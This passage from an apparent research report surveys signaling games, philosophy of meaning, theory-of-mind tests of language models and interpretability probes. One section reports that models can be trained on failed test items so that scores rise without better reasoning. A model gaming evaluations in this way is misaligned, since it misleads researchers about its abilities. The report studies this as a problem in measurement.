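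The camera and the robot can play the smallest version of this game. Each door is equally likely to be the open one, and both machines get 1 if the robot goes to the open door and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives their average payoff for several combinations of rules.

| | Robot: high → left, low → right | Robot: high → right, low → left | Robot: always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: left → high, right → low | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
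| Camera: left → low, right → high | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Camera: always high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that ignores the beeps and always goes left earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If both machines use a high beep for left and a low beep for right, they earn ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The opposite code also earns 1 if both use it. But if the camera uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot goes to the wrong door every time, and they earn 0.

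Machines with opposite codes do worse than machines that don't communicate, even though each beep carries one bit of information in Claude Shannon's sense, enough to remove all uncertainty about two equally likely doors. The pairs that earn 1 get no more information than this, and the robot that earns 0 also responds to every beep. Whether a message is intelligible therefore depends on its receiver and can't be determined by examining the message alone.

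Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues note in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that the shared codes are the only strict equilibria, meaning that either machine would do worse if it alone changed its rule. A camera that always gives a high beep and a robot that always goes left are also in equilibrium, but not a strict one. Neither can gain by changing its rule alone, because the robot ignores the beep and the beep is always the same.

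Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation. In 1996 Brian Skyrms dropped both assumptions and showed that natural selection can produce shared codes even in organisms with little or no psychology. Trial-and-error learning can also produce them, which is why researchers also use signaling games to study trained neural networks. Skyrms explains in *Signals* that when there are only two states, both equally likely, every equilibrium other than a shared code is unstable, so evolution won't settle on one.

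Other versions of the game are less favorable to communication. If the left door is open 90% of the time, a robot that always goes left earns 0.9, and Huttegger and colleagues report that from some starting points evolution then leads to receivers that ignore the signals. With three or more states, a partly shared code can also persist. Suppose three doors are equally likely to be open. A low beep means the left or the middle door, and a medium or high beep means the right one. The robot will find the open door two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third by guessing, so a code can score well above chance without distinguishing all the states.

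Pairs of machines that develop codes separately need not develop the same one. With n states, n signals and n acts, there are n! perfect codes. If all are equally likely, two pairs will develop the same code half the time when n is 2, but only once in 3,628,800 times when n is 10.

Lewis considered only players whose interests largely coincide. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state games in which the players' preferences agreed to different degrees. More agreement generally allowed more informative signaling. But a few games had equilibria with informative signals even though the sender and receiver ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state. A robot may therefore have reason to act on a camera's signals even if their payoffs differ greatly.

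### Quine and Davidson: interpreting a stranger

A convention helps only those who already share it. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist who must translate a completely unfamiliar language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs by and a local person says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes when people agree. But the word might instead refer to the rabbit's attached parts or to a brief stage of its life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before only helps if the linguist has translated "same" correctly. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers do, with no further fact to make one of them right.

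The robot could face a small version of this problem if it started without a code and learned by listening to beeps and bumping into doors. As long as exactly one door is open, a high beep might mean "the left door is open", "the right door is closed" or "go left". Opening both doors would help to separate the two descriptions. Lewis also proposed a way to tell descriptions from commands by who has more discretion. A beep is a description if the camera always beeps the same way for a given door and the robot decides what to do about it, and a command if the camera decides and the robot complies. Quine's deeper worry is that some alternatives would fit the results of every such test, but those would also make no difference to where the robot goes.

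In Donald Davidson's "radical interpretation", which he set out in 1973, an interpreter tries to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. In one of his examples, Kurt accepts "Es regnet" as true when it is raining near him. This suggests that the sentence means that it is raining, but only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. Davidson therefore held that interpreters must follow a principle of charity and treat a speaker as mostly correct and consistent by the interpreters' own standards. Otherwise they could assign any meaning to a sentence and attribute any mismatch with the facts to the speaker's false beliefs.

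Suppose someone has installed the camera's lens so that it reverses left and right, and the camera gives a high beep whenever the right door is open. Either a high beep means "right" and the camera is always correct, or it means "left" and the camera is always wrong. The principle of charity favors "right", and a robot that adopts this reading will earn 1.

Davidson allowed his interpreter only facts about behavior. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains that Lewis's interpreter instead knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and has to work out from this what he believes, desires and means. An interpreter with that much knowledge of the camera would find the reversed lens, but whether the beep means "left" would still depend on whether its meaning comes from the designer's plan or from how the machines use it.

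### What a shared code leaves out

If a camera and a robot share a code in which a high beep means "turn left", they are not yet communicating as speakers do, on Grice's view. The robot can respond to the beep as a smoke alarm responds to smoke, without any idea that something is trying to inform it. Davidson would object further, because he held that having beliefs requires grasping that a belief can be false, and that one can ascribe a belief only as part of a large network of others. Turning left at a high beep is not evidence that the robot has this grasp or such a network of beliefs.

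Davidson also thought that speakers can understand each other without a shared code. In a 1986 paper, he discussed Mrs. Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her audience understands her even though no convention gives her words that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists Davidson and Noam Chomsky as holding that convention sheds no light on language.

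Thom Scott-Phillips, whose view Planer and Godfrey-Smith criticize, holds that communication is either coded, relying on fixed associations, or inferential, relying on the recognition of intentions. He doubts that a gradual transition between the two makes sense.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that communication falls on a spectrum between following a fixed code and working out why someone acted as they did. Subordinate female baboons treat a threat grunt as aimed at them after a recent fight with the caller, but not after a recent grooming session. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food by imitating other species' alarm calls and is more likely to switch calls after a failed attempt. Both animals do more than follow a fixed code, though much less than people do. For example, a hunter might cut an X on a tree to tell his partner that he has already searched that way, relying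 on the partner to work out why he did it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith think their framework explains even this, because each hunter adjusts his behavior to what he expects of the other.

They also object that Grice concentrates on the speaker and Davidson on the interpreter, even though producing and interpreting signs shape each other. They think a sign's meaning is fully explained once we have described what speaker and interpreter do with it, what this achieves and why they do it.

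The baboons and drongos make it plausible that understanding comes in degrees. Even if the path from the beep to the hunter's X is gradual, understanding may still begin somewhere along it. Whether one machine understands another then depends on how much the receiver can do beyond applying the code.

### Ascribing beliefs and intentions to AI systems

Grice's and Davidson's accounts apply to machines only if machines have something like beliefs and intentions. Chalmers proposes a research program called propositional interpretability, which would describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes such as beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities. He argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude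 to the proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", an ongoing record of a system's most relevant attitudes. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody could know everything about Karl's brain, but researchers have nearly complete access to a model's weights and internal states. They lack a full theory of how such states get their content.

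Access to a system's internal states may not fully reveal their content, because popular theories hold that content depends partly on the system's surroundings. Two identical cameras in different buildings could be in the same internal state even though their beeps are about different doors.

To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers uses a broader notion of attitudes. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk at the Simons Foundation, he similarly describes chatbots as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that interpretivists define belief exactly as Chalmers defines quasi-belief, except that he only stipulates the definition. People can use this definition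 to discuss a model's behavior, but stipulating it can't show that the model has the intentions Grice had in mind.

Interpretivists hold that having beliefs is nothing more than being interpretable as having them. Lederman and Mahowald rely on this view when they credit models with intentions. Millière and Buckner describe a similar, strong argument by Cappelen and Dever, which starts from the premise that people consistently and literally say that chatbots answer questions. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies the everyday description also justifies ascribing beliefs and intentions to chatbots. The weak point is the everyday description, since people may also say that a calculator answers questions. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

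In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask for more than interpretable behavior, examining both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

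Measuring a model's beliefs is difficult too. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state must track the truth, cohere with other such states, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide what the model does. In their experiments, probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlates with truth.

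Even with a reliable method, researchers would learn only what each machine believes. An observer might sensibly ascribe beliefs to both the camera and the robot without any reason to think the robot ascribes beliefs to the camera.

### Wittgenstein: rules and private languages

All these accounts rely on a difference between using a sign correctly and using it incorrectly. Ludwig Wittgenstein examined that difference in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with the example of a teacher who trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and thinks he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers all fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Further instructions can't exclude every misunderstanding, because he could misunderstand those too. Wittgenstein turned instead to the shared practice in which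 people train and correct one another and mostly agree on how to continue.

The robot would have a similar problem in a building where one door is above the other. Its past success does not determine whether a high beep now stands for the upper door. Researchers can find out where the robot goes, but to call this right or wrong they need a standard outside the robot, such as the payoff or the camera's rule.

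In his argument against a private language, Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The diarist defines "S" only by concentrating on the sensation, and nobody else could learn what it means. The next time he writes "S", he has no way to check whether he has remembered the sensation correctly. Whatever seems right to him will count as right, so Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of being right in this case.

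A code that two machines invent is not private in this sense, even if it looks strange, because each beep can be checked against the doors and an outsider who watched for long enough could learn the code. Invented jargon, such as that of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, is also obscure rather than private if someone could find out what counts as using it correctly.

Agreement between machines does not always confirm that they have interpreted a message correctly. Wittgenstein compared checking a memory against itself to buying several copies of a morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Two copies of one model that agree about what a message means may likewise share a mistake.

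Checking whether a sign is used correctly doesn't require a second speaker either. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that individuals very often have conventions of their own, which coordinate their past and future selves. Someone who puts red stickers on files that are safe to throw away would eventually notice if they forgot the rule and threw away the wrong files. A model that leaves notes for its later sessions could have a similar convention. If further training changed how it used the notes, its old ones might become unintelligible to it.

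Wittgenstein would probably have resisted the idea that a machine can understand. He wrote that we say only that human beings, and things like them, think. But one can use his point about correctness without deciding how much like a human being a machine would have to be to count as thinking.

### Five tests of intelligibility

The following tests, ordered roughly from least to most demanding, check whether a pair of machines meets the requirements of these accounts. The list is original to this report.

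1. The presence of a message affects the receiver. One compares what the receiver does with a message and without one. A robot that wakes up at any beep passes, and so does a language model whose answer changes when someone adds a string of nonsense.
2. This message affects the receiver differently from another. One swaps the high beep for the low one and holds everything else fixed. The robot with the opposite code passes this test while earning 0.
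3. The receiver uses the content correctly. It has to do better than it could without the message, which means better than 0.5 with equally likely doors, or better than 0.9 if the left door is open 90% of the time. A signaling convention is enough for this.
4. The receiver can restate the message, apply it to new cases and spot errors in it. The robot fails, because all it can do with a beep is turn. A language model may produce a plausible paraphrase without being able to use it, so a stricter version gives the paraphrase to a system that has not seen the original and checks whether that system can act on it.
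5. The receiver can say why the sender produced the message. This comes closest to what Grice required. One has to keep the words the same and vary the sender's reason, so that a sentence is sincere advice in one case and a bluff in another.

A listener can pass a later test without passing the earlier ones. For example, someone who hears two friends whispering in Finnish just before her birthday may guess why they are whispering without understanding a word.

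## Tests of whether models reason correctly about what others know and believe

To explain why someone sent a message, a receiver has to work out what the sender knows and wants. Researchers have mostly tested language models for this ability using stories that psychologists first used with children.

### The false-belief task

In one story from Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), John shuts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box, closes the box and goes to work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model has to complete one sentence about which container the cat jumps out of (the box) and another about where John will look for it (the basket).

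Psychologists make John's belief false because, if Mark had left the cat alone, a child with no idea of beliefs could say where John would look simply by saying where the cat was. Once Mark has moved the cat, the child has to set aside what she knows and go by what John saw. If she correctly says both where the cat is and where John will look, she can apparently ascribe to someone else a belief she knows to be false.

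Another common version uses a closed container with the wrong label. The child knows what is inside and has to say what someone who has only read the label will expect to find.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Kosinski's first results, in February 2023, started a lively debate. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 90% of his tasks, and he suggested that language models might have developed theory of mind as a by-product of learning language.

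Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by making eight small changes to two of the stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In other versions, the probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when she believed a friend who had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

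The model's answers about Sam were inconsistent. When the bag was transparent, it predicted that she believed the bag held chocolate, but also that she was delighted to find it because she loved popcorn. An accidental extra space in the prompt changed the second answer from popcorn to chocolate.

Ullman also asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark moved it to the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, as if people in such stories always look in the wrong place. This question is flawed because the story says neither man knows what happened while he was away, which could suggest that something did happen. GPT-3.5's errors on the other altered stories are harder to excuse.

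Ullman argued that one failure of this kind should count for more than many successes. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't score it 99% on multiplication, because it probably memorized the small ones.

Kosinski's final version had 40 tasks and was much stricter. Besides the false-belief story, each task had three control stories in which the character's belief is true. For example, John might stay and watch the move, or Mark might phone to tell him about it. Kosinski also reversed all four stories by swapping the locations or the labels. With two questions per story, a model had to answer 16 questions correctly to solve a single task. A model answering by coin toss would succeed about once in 65,536 attempts.

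GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. Much of its early success therefore probably came from something like a rule that the character is wrong. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the tasks with misleading labels and 60% of those with moved objects. Kosinski compared this to the performance of six-year-olds, although studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

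He also objected that Ullman had changed only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail with a transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for the second objection by altering such stories one step at a time. Models often missed the inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. But trouble with transparency can't explain why GPT-3.5 also failed when Sam had written the label herself.

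Neither Kosinski nor Ullman had tested people on the same items. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, people and models all scored near the maximum. The GPT models again did badly on stories with changes like Ullman's. The 757 people who took these versions did better than the models but still failed half of them, so the changes were evidently less trivial than they looked.

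Strachan and colleagues also tested models on stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, when Jill has only just bought them. GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't say, and it did worse than people on this test. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original question, apparently because it was biased toward saying that characters don't know things. The correct answer to that question is always "no", so a model with this bias can score well without working out what the character knows.

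### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that a company can train a model on the items it failed, which they call "training away" the test. The model then improves on those items without necessarily reasoning any better about beliefs. Researchers can't rule this out for models that a company offers online and keeps updating, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models with fixed, public weights.

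A model can also give the right answer by relying on what is usually true. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne knowing, a model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Swapping the two rooms would expose this, because the model would still answer "the kitchen" even though Anne had left the fork in the bedroom.

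When researchers make test items harder by adding characters, objects and events, a model may fail because it has lost track of the story rather than because it can't reason about beliefs. Hu and colleagues recommend control questions that separately test other demands, such as following the story.

Describing a scene in words can also change what people infer from it. Suppose the story about the transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside. A child watching the scene performed with puppets would hardly notice this, but a reader expects a writer to mention only what matters and may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label after all. A model that makes this mistake may be reasoning too much about the writer's intentions, which is itself a use of theory of mind.

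### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* criticizes most theory-of-mind tests as "spectatorial" because a model can pass them by answering questions about a person, without having to interact with that person.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behavior to them. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the difference between what the best possible response to that partner would have earned in each round and what the model earned, summed over all rounds.

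In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays Rock, a player who always chooses Paper earns 1 point per round, and one who chooses at random averages about 0. The table converts the researchers' regret figures into points per round and compares two models with a simple learning program that counts the opponent's moves.

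| Player | Correct predictions | Points per round, as played | Points per round, had it acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Llama 2 could predict the opponent's next move almost perfectly but played about as well as someone choosing at random. The researchers asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, but not having the prediction available when choosing a move may not fully explain the poor play. The newer Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round relative to the best play when the prompt gave it the opponent's actual next move. The DeepSeek model, which had learned to produce written reasoning, played well but predicted badly.

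These results show that neither ability guarantees the other. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because an opponent that always plays Rock has no changing beliefs to track. The counting program made the best predictions, though it has no concept of a mind. A model trained to continue text may likewise continue "Rock, Rock, Rock" easily.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that later models play repeated Rock, Paper, Scissors significantly better than GPT-4, which could do some basic modeling of its opponents but played worse than people. OpenAI's smaller open model GPT OSS 120B still played worse than people, and its play declined as the record of past rounds grew longer.

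### Acting on what a teammate believes

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, turned the false-belief story into a game in which beliefs affect what the player should do. Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024.

In one scenario, the model's teammate B puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. An opponent then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. B must next say what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns the team 1 point. Before B answers, the model can tell or ask a player something, which loses the team half a point, or do nothing, which loses none. Telling B about the ball earns a net 0.5 points, while doing nothing earns 0 because B will say "apple". If B had stayed in the room and seen the swap, doing nothing would earn 1 point and telling B would still earn only 0.5.

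When the models had to act without any written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The most recent ones matched people on tasks about what others know, believe or intend. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect.

Ackerman then retested some of the better models without written reasoning. They correctly identified a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time, but averaged only 64% when they had to decide whether to tell a teammate something and the teammate's belief could be true or false. Always telling would score 50%. The difference resembles the gap Riemer and colleagues found, though the two scores aren't fully comparable. The models were asked about a belief only when it was false, while many of their wrong decisions were to tell teammates what they already believed. Kosinski had found much the same weakness in GPT-3.5 using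 true-belief controls.

When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed, the average rose to 97%. These models could therefore choose the right move once they were given the beliefs. They had trouble working out the beliefs from the story and using them in the same step, which may be why written reasoning helps so much.

Another result suggests that the successful models were tracking beliefs, not just matching familiar stories. Adding irrelevant events hardly affected their scores without written reasoning, but adding events that changed what someone knew or believed lowered them. The models were much worse at recognizing what they themselves didn't know. When a scenario had them leave the room while others stayed, they often failed to ask whether the contents of the bag had changed, and without written reasoning none did much better than chance.

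### When the other agent is also a model

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts Decrypto, a board game about secret messages, for language models. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four numbered keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice draws a three-digit code and gives a public hint for each digit. For 2-3-4 she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob tries to work out the code, and so does an eavesdropper, Eve, who doesn't know the keywords.

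After each turn, everyone sees the correct code. If earlier hints for the digit 3 were "lightning" and "Zeus", Eve can guess that a later hint about storms also means 3. Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can understand because he knows the keywords, but that Eve can't work out from the old hints. Bob does best if he also considers what Alice thinks Eve knows, since Alice may have chosen an odd hint to keep Eve from guessing the code.

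Lupu and colleagues first tried simple programs that choose and decode hints using a table of how similar words are. Two programs with the same table can play extremely well even with obscure hints, but with different tables they soon fail. In one table, "oil" was the 50th closest hint word to "fire", and in the other it wasn't among the closest 1,000, so a hint that is intelligible to one program can be useless to another that plays by the same rules. With moderately obscure hints, pairs of these programs still decoded each other's hints and did better than any of the language models the researchers paired, including GPT-4o.

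The researchers also recorded ten games between human teammates, who won four, and replayed them with a model in Bob's place. Over three runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won an average of 17% of the games and GPT-4o won 3%, while the word-table programs won none. The sample is small, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the human Alice had been adapting her hints to a human Bob and couldn't adapt to a model's mistakes.

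In a further experiment, a model playing Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Eve got the code right about 52% of the time, but most models predicted that she would get it right on nearly every turn, even the first, when she had no old hints and could only pick one of 24 codes at random. Telling the models explicitly that Eve didn't know the keywords didn't help. Only Llama 3.1 70B, an older model without training in written reasoning, recognized that Eve would have to guess.

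Llama 3.1 nevertheless had the lowest prediction accuracy. A player who always predicts that Eve will find the code is right about 52% of the time without considering her point of view. In this case, the mistake that the experiment was meant to detect raised the accuracy score.

Those models are now old. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Google's more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a simpler game. Two models are each given a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one might be a chef and the other a gardener, and the words might be "knife", "spade", "herb" and "time". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, and both players know who knows what.

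| Who knows the other's profession | Word both should pick | How often models both picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | herb | Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always; most others less than half the time |
| Only the chef | spade | Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always; most others 20–30% |
| Neither | time | Most 10–30% with a prompt to think about the partner, and almost never without one; Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it |

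When only the chef knows the other's profession, the chef should realize that the gardener can't aim for "herb" and will probably pick "spade". If the gardener always picked "spade" and the chef picked at random, they would agree on it 25% of the time, and most models did no better than that. The failures came mainly from the player who knew more. As in Decrypto, models often acted as if their partner knew what they knew.

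Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, so it may have had an advantage in finding the connections it had put there, much as the word-table programs did with a shared table. The case in which neither player knows the other's profession is also debatable, because "time" stands out only to a player who notices that the other words relate to particular jobs, and the instructions don't explain how the list works.

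It is still unclear whether models predict other models better or worse than they predict people, and Lupu and colleagues leave the question to future research. Their results suggest that skill with one kind of partner doesn't carry over to the other. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest language model when models played with each other, but when people gave the hints, it won no games and misunderstood more hints than GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B did. Models also understood copies of themselves no better than they understood other models. A fair comparison would require the same model to decode equally difficult hints from people and from models.

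### What a score can establish

Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers often disagree about whether models have theory of mind because they are asking different questions. One question is whether a model infers the same mental states from someone's behavior as people do. Another is whether it uses the same process to infer them. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind have mostly studied the first question, while those who deny it have mostly studied the second.

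In the mirror test, an animal that sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead supposedly recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Passing the test wouldn't show that the robot recognizes itself, nor would it show that the test is worthless for animals.

Hu and colleagues think evaluations should test how a model reaches its answers. But requiring the same process as people seems too strict, since a calculator can compute 213 × 261 without using a schoolchild's method. It matters more whether the model's method keeps working when the story changes.

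A test score can show that a system gets certain kinds of items right under certain conditions, and good controls can rule out specific shortcuts, such as assuming that the character is always wrong. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want researchers to also test for associative learning, as they do with animals, and to build a case from several kinds of evidence. Enough success of this sort could amount to understanding what others believe on an ability-based account of understanding, but it remains indirect evidence on a model-based account.

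Even a perfect score would not show whether the model uses anything specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that parts of a model that respond when a belief no longer matches the world also respond to an outdated photograph. Treating a belief like an outdated photograph may work well for John and the cat. It would help less with someone who refuses to believe bad news, because nothing about a photograph corresponds to that refusal.

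### Whether understanding a person takes more than prediction

Many people would hesitate to say that a model understood a grieving man, even if it could predict everything he would say and do. Chen and colleagues describe the view that understanding a person means reconstructing their perspective "from within", and that understanding grief requires experiencing what it is like.

That view combines two requirements. Taking someone's perspective can mean reasoning from what they know and want instead of from what you know and want. The models that expected Eve to find the code on the first turn failed to do this, and they could have got it right without feeling anything. The counting program shows that a system can predict correctly without taking anyone's perspective, so it is reasonable to require both. Researchers can test for perspective-taking by giving the model information that the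 other person lacks.

A further requirement might be having felt what the other person feels. This has some appeal, because a widow often seems to understand a newly bereaved friend in a way that a well-read acquaintance doesn't. But she may also notice more, for instance that her friend dreads Sunday afternoons more than the funeral. If so, her advantage would show up in her predictions and responses, and part of what we credit to her feelings may be knowledge she gained through them.

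Chen and colleagues make a similar reply. Even if nobody can build an adequate internal model of love without having been in love, they argue, the experience would be a cause of the understanding, and the understanding would consist in the resulting model. A system that somehow acquired the same model from other people's writing would understand love as well as those people do.

This reply doesn't show that such a system is possible. If experience is the only way to get the right internal model, a machine that feels nothing will never have it, and we should expect its predictions about love and grief to fail somewhere. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's predictions about bereaved people with predictions made by people who have lost someone close and by people who haven't.

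Someone who thinks understanding others includes sharing their feelings won't accept any such result as evidence of understanding. But that requirement would do little to separate good from bad understanding between two machines that feel nothing, since neither has a feeling for the other to share. Even between such machines, a model playing Bob would have to work out what Alice knows.

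## Evidence from inside models

Two models can give the same answer about John and the cat even if one works out what John knows and the other relies on familiar story patterns. Researchers try to tell such models apart by examining their internal states. Their clearest successes have involved things simpler than beliefs, such as the state of a board game.

### Reading and rewriting an Othello board

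In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it a board or the rules. Li's team withheld every game that began with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

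The network might have learned only which moves tend to follow which, or it might have been keeping track of the board. Researchers can find out by combining a probe with an intervention:

1. They run the network on many games and record its internal state at one layer after each move.
2. They label each recorded state with what is really on a given square, which they work out from the rules.
3. They train a probe to predict the label from the state alone. A linear probe relies only on weighted sums of the numbers in the state, as Lasri and colleagues' probe for grammatical number did.
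4. They test the probe on new games.
5. They change the internal state so that the probe would read, say, a white disc as black. They leave the rest of the state alone and let the remaining layers run.
6. They check whether the network now names moves that are legal on the real board or on the altered one.

Li and colleagues' linear probes made many mistakes. Probes that were small neural networks reduced the error rate to 1.7%, but a probe that powerful might be computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Suppose a number in the network is 1 when a square holds a disc of the player about to move, and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A black disc then gives 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so a linear probe for "black" finds no consistent signal, while a linear probe for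 "mine" does. With this change, linear probes could read every square almost perfectly.

Researchers also altered the network's internal board to test whether the network uses it. Suppose Black can play C7 only because this would trap a white disc on D6. If the network uses its internal board, it should stop predicting C7 when researchers make it represent D6 as black. Li and colleagues flipped discs in this way, Nanda and colleagues erased them, and in both cases the network predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. Its internal states therefore meet both the information condition and the use condition for representing the board.

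This is good evidence of a usable internal state, but it has little to do with understanding the opponent. The network has to track whose turn it is to tell "mine" from "yours", and it can identify legal moves without representing what the other player is planning.

### A street map that could not exist

A model can predict well without such an orderly inner picture. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained similar networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always produced legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from their internal states.

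But the networks often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, even though the same onward routes should be open from there. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions included streets that ran in physically impossible directions or passed over other streets. Some of the networks also did much worse when forced to take detours.

A probe for the taxi's location checks one fact at a time, so it can succeed even if the facts don't fit together. The Othello interventions are a stronger test, because a change to one square has to alter which moves are legal on other squares. The taxi networks were reliable only near familiar cases, like the version of LOOK-UP that filled the gaps in its table with straight lines.

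### Concepts, facts and rules

Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding consists in grasping connections, and their three tiers differ in what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures, and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Its strongest activations came only from that bridge. When the researchers fixed activation along this direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model steered conversations on any topic to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

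Beckmann and Queloz use the term "state-of-the-world understanding" for understanding that connects concepts into facts. Some of these facts are fixed, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, but the Othello network also tracks facts that change with every move.

Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Their main example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 55 + 71 = 126, the answer is 13. This network went through grokking, the shift from memorized examples to a general method. The method turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how quickly the angle grows. It then adds the two angles using formulas from trigonometry such as

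cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Angles repeat after a full circle, so this also accounts for the remainder. Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 if c is correct.

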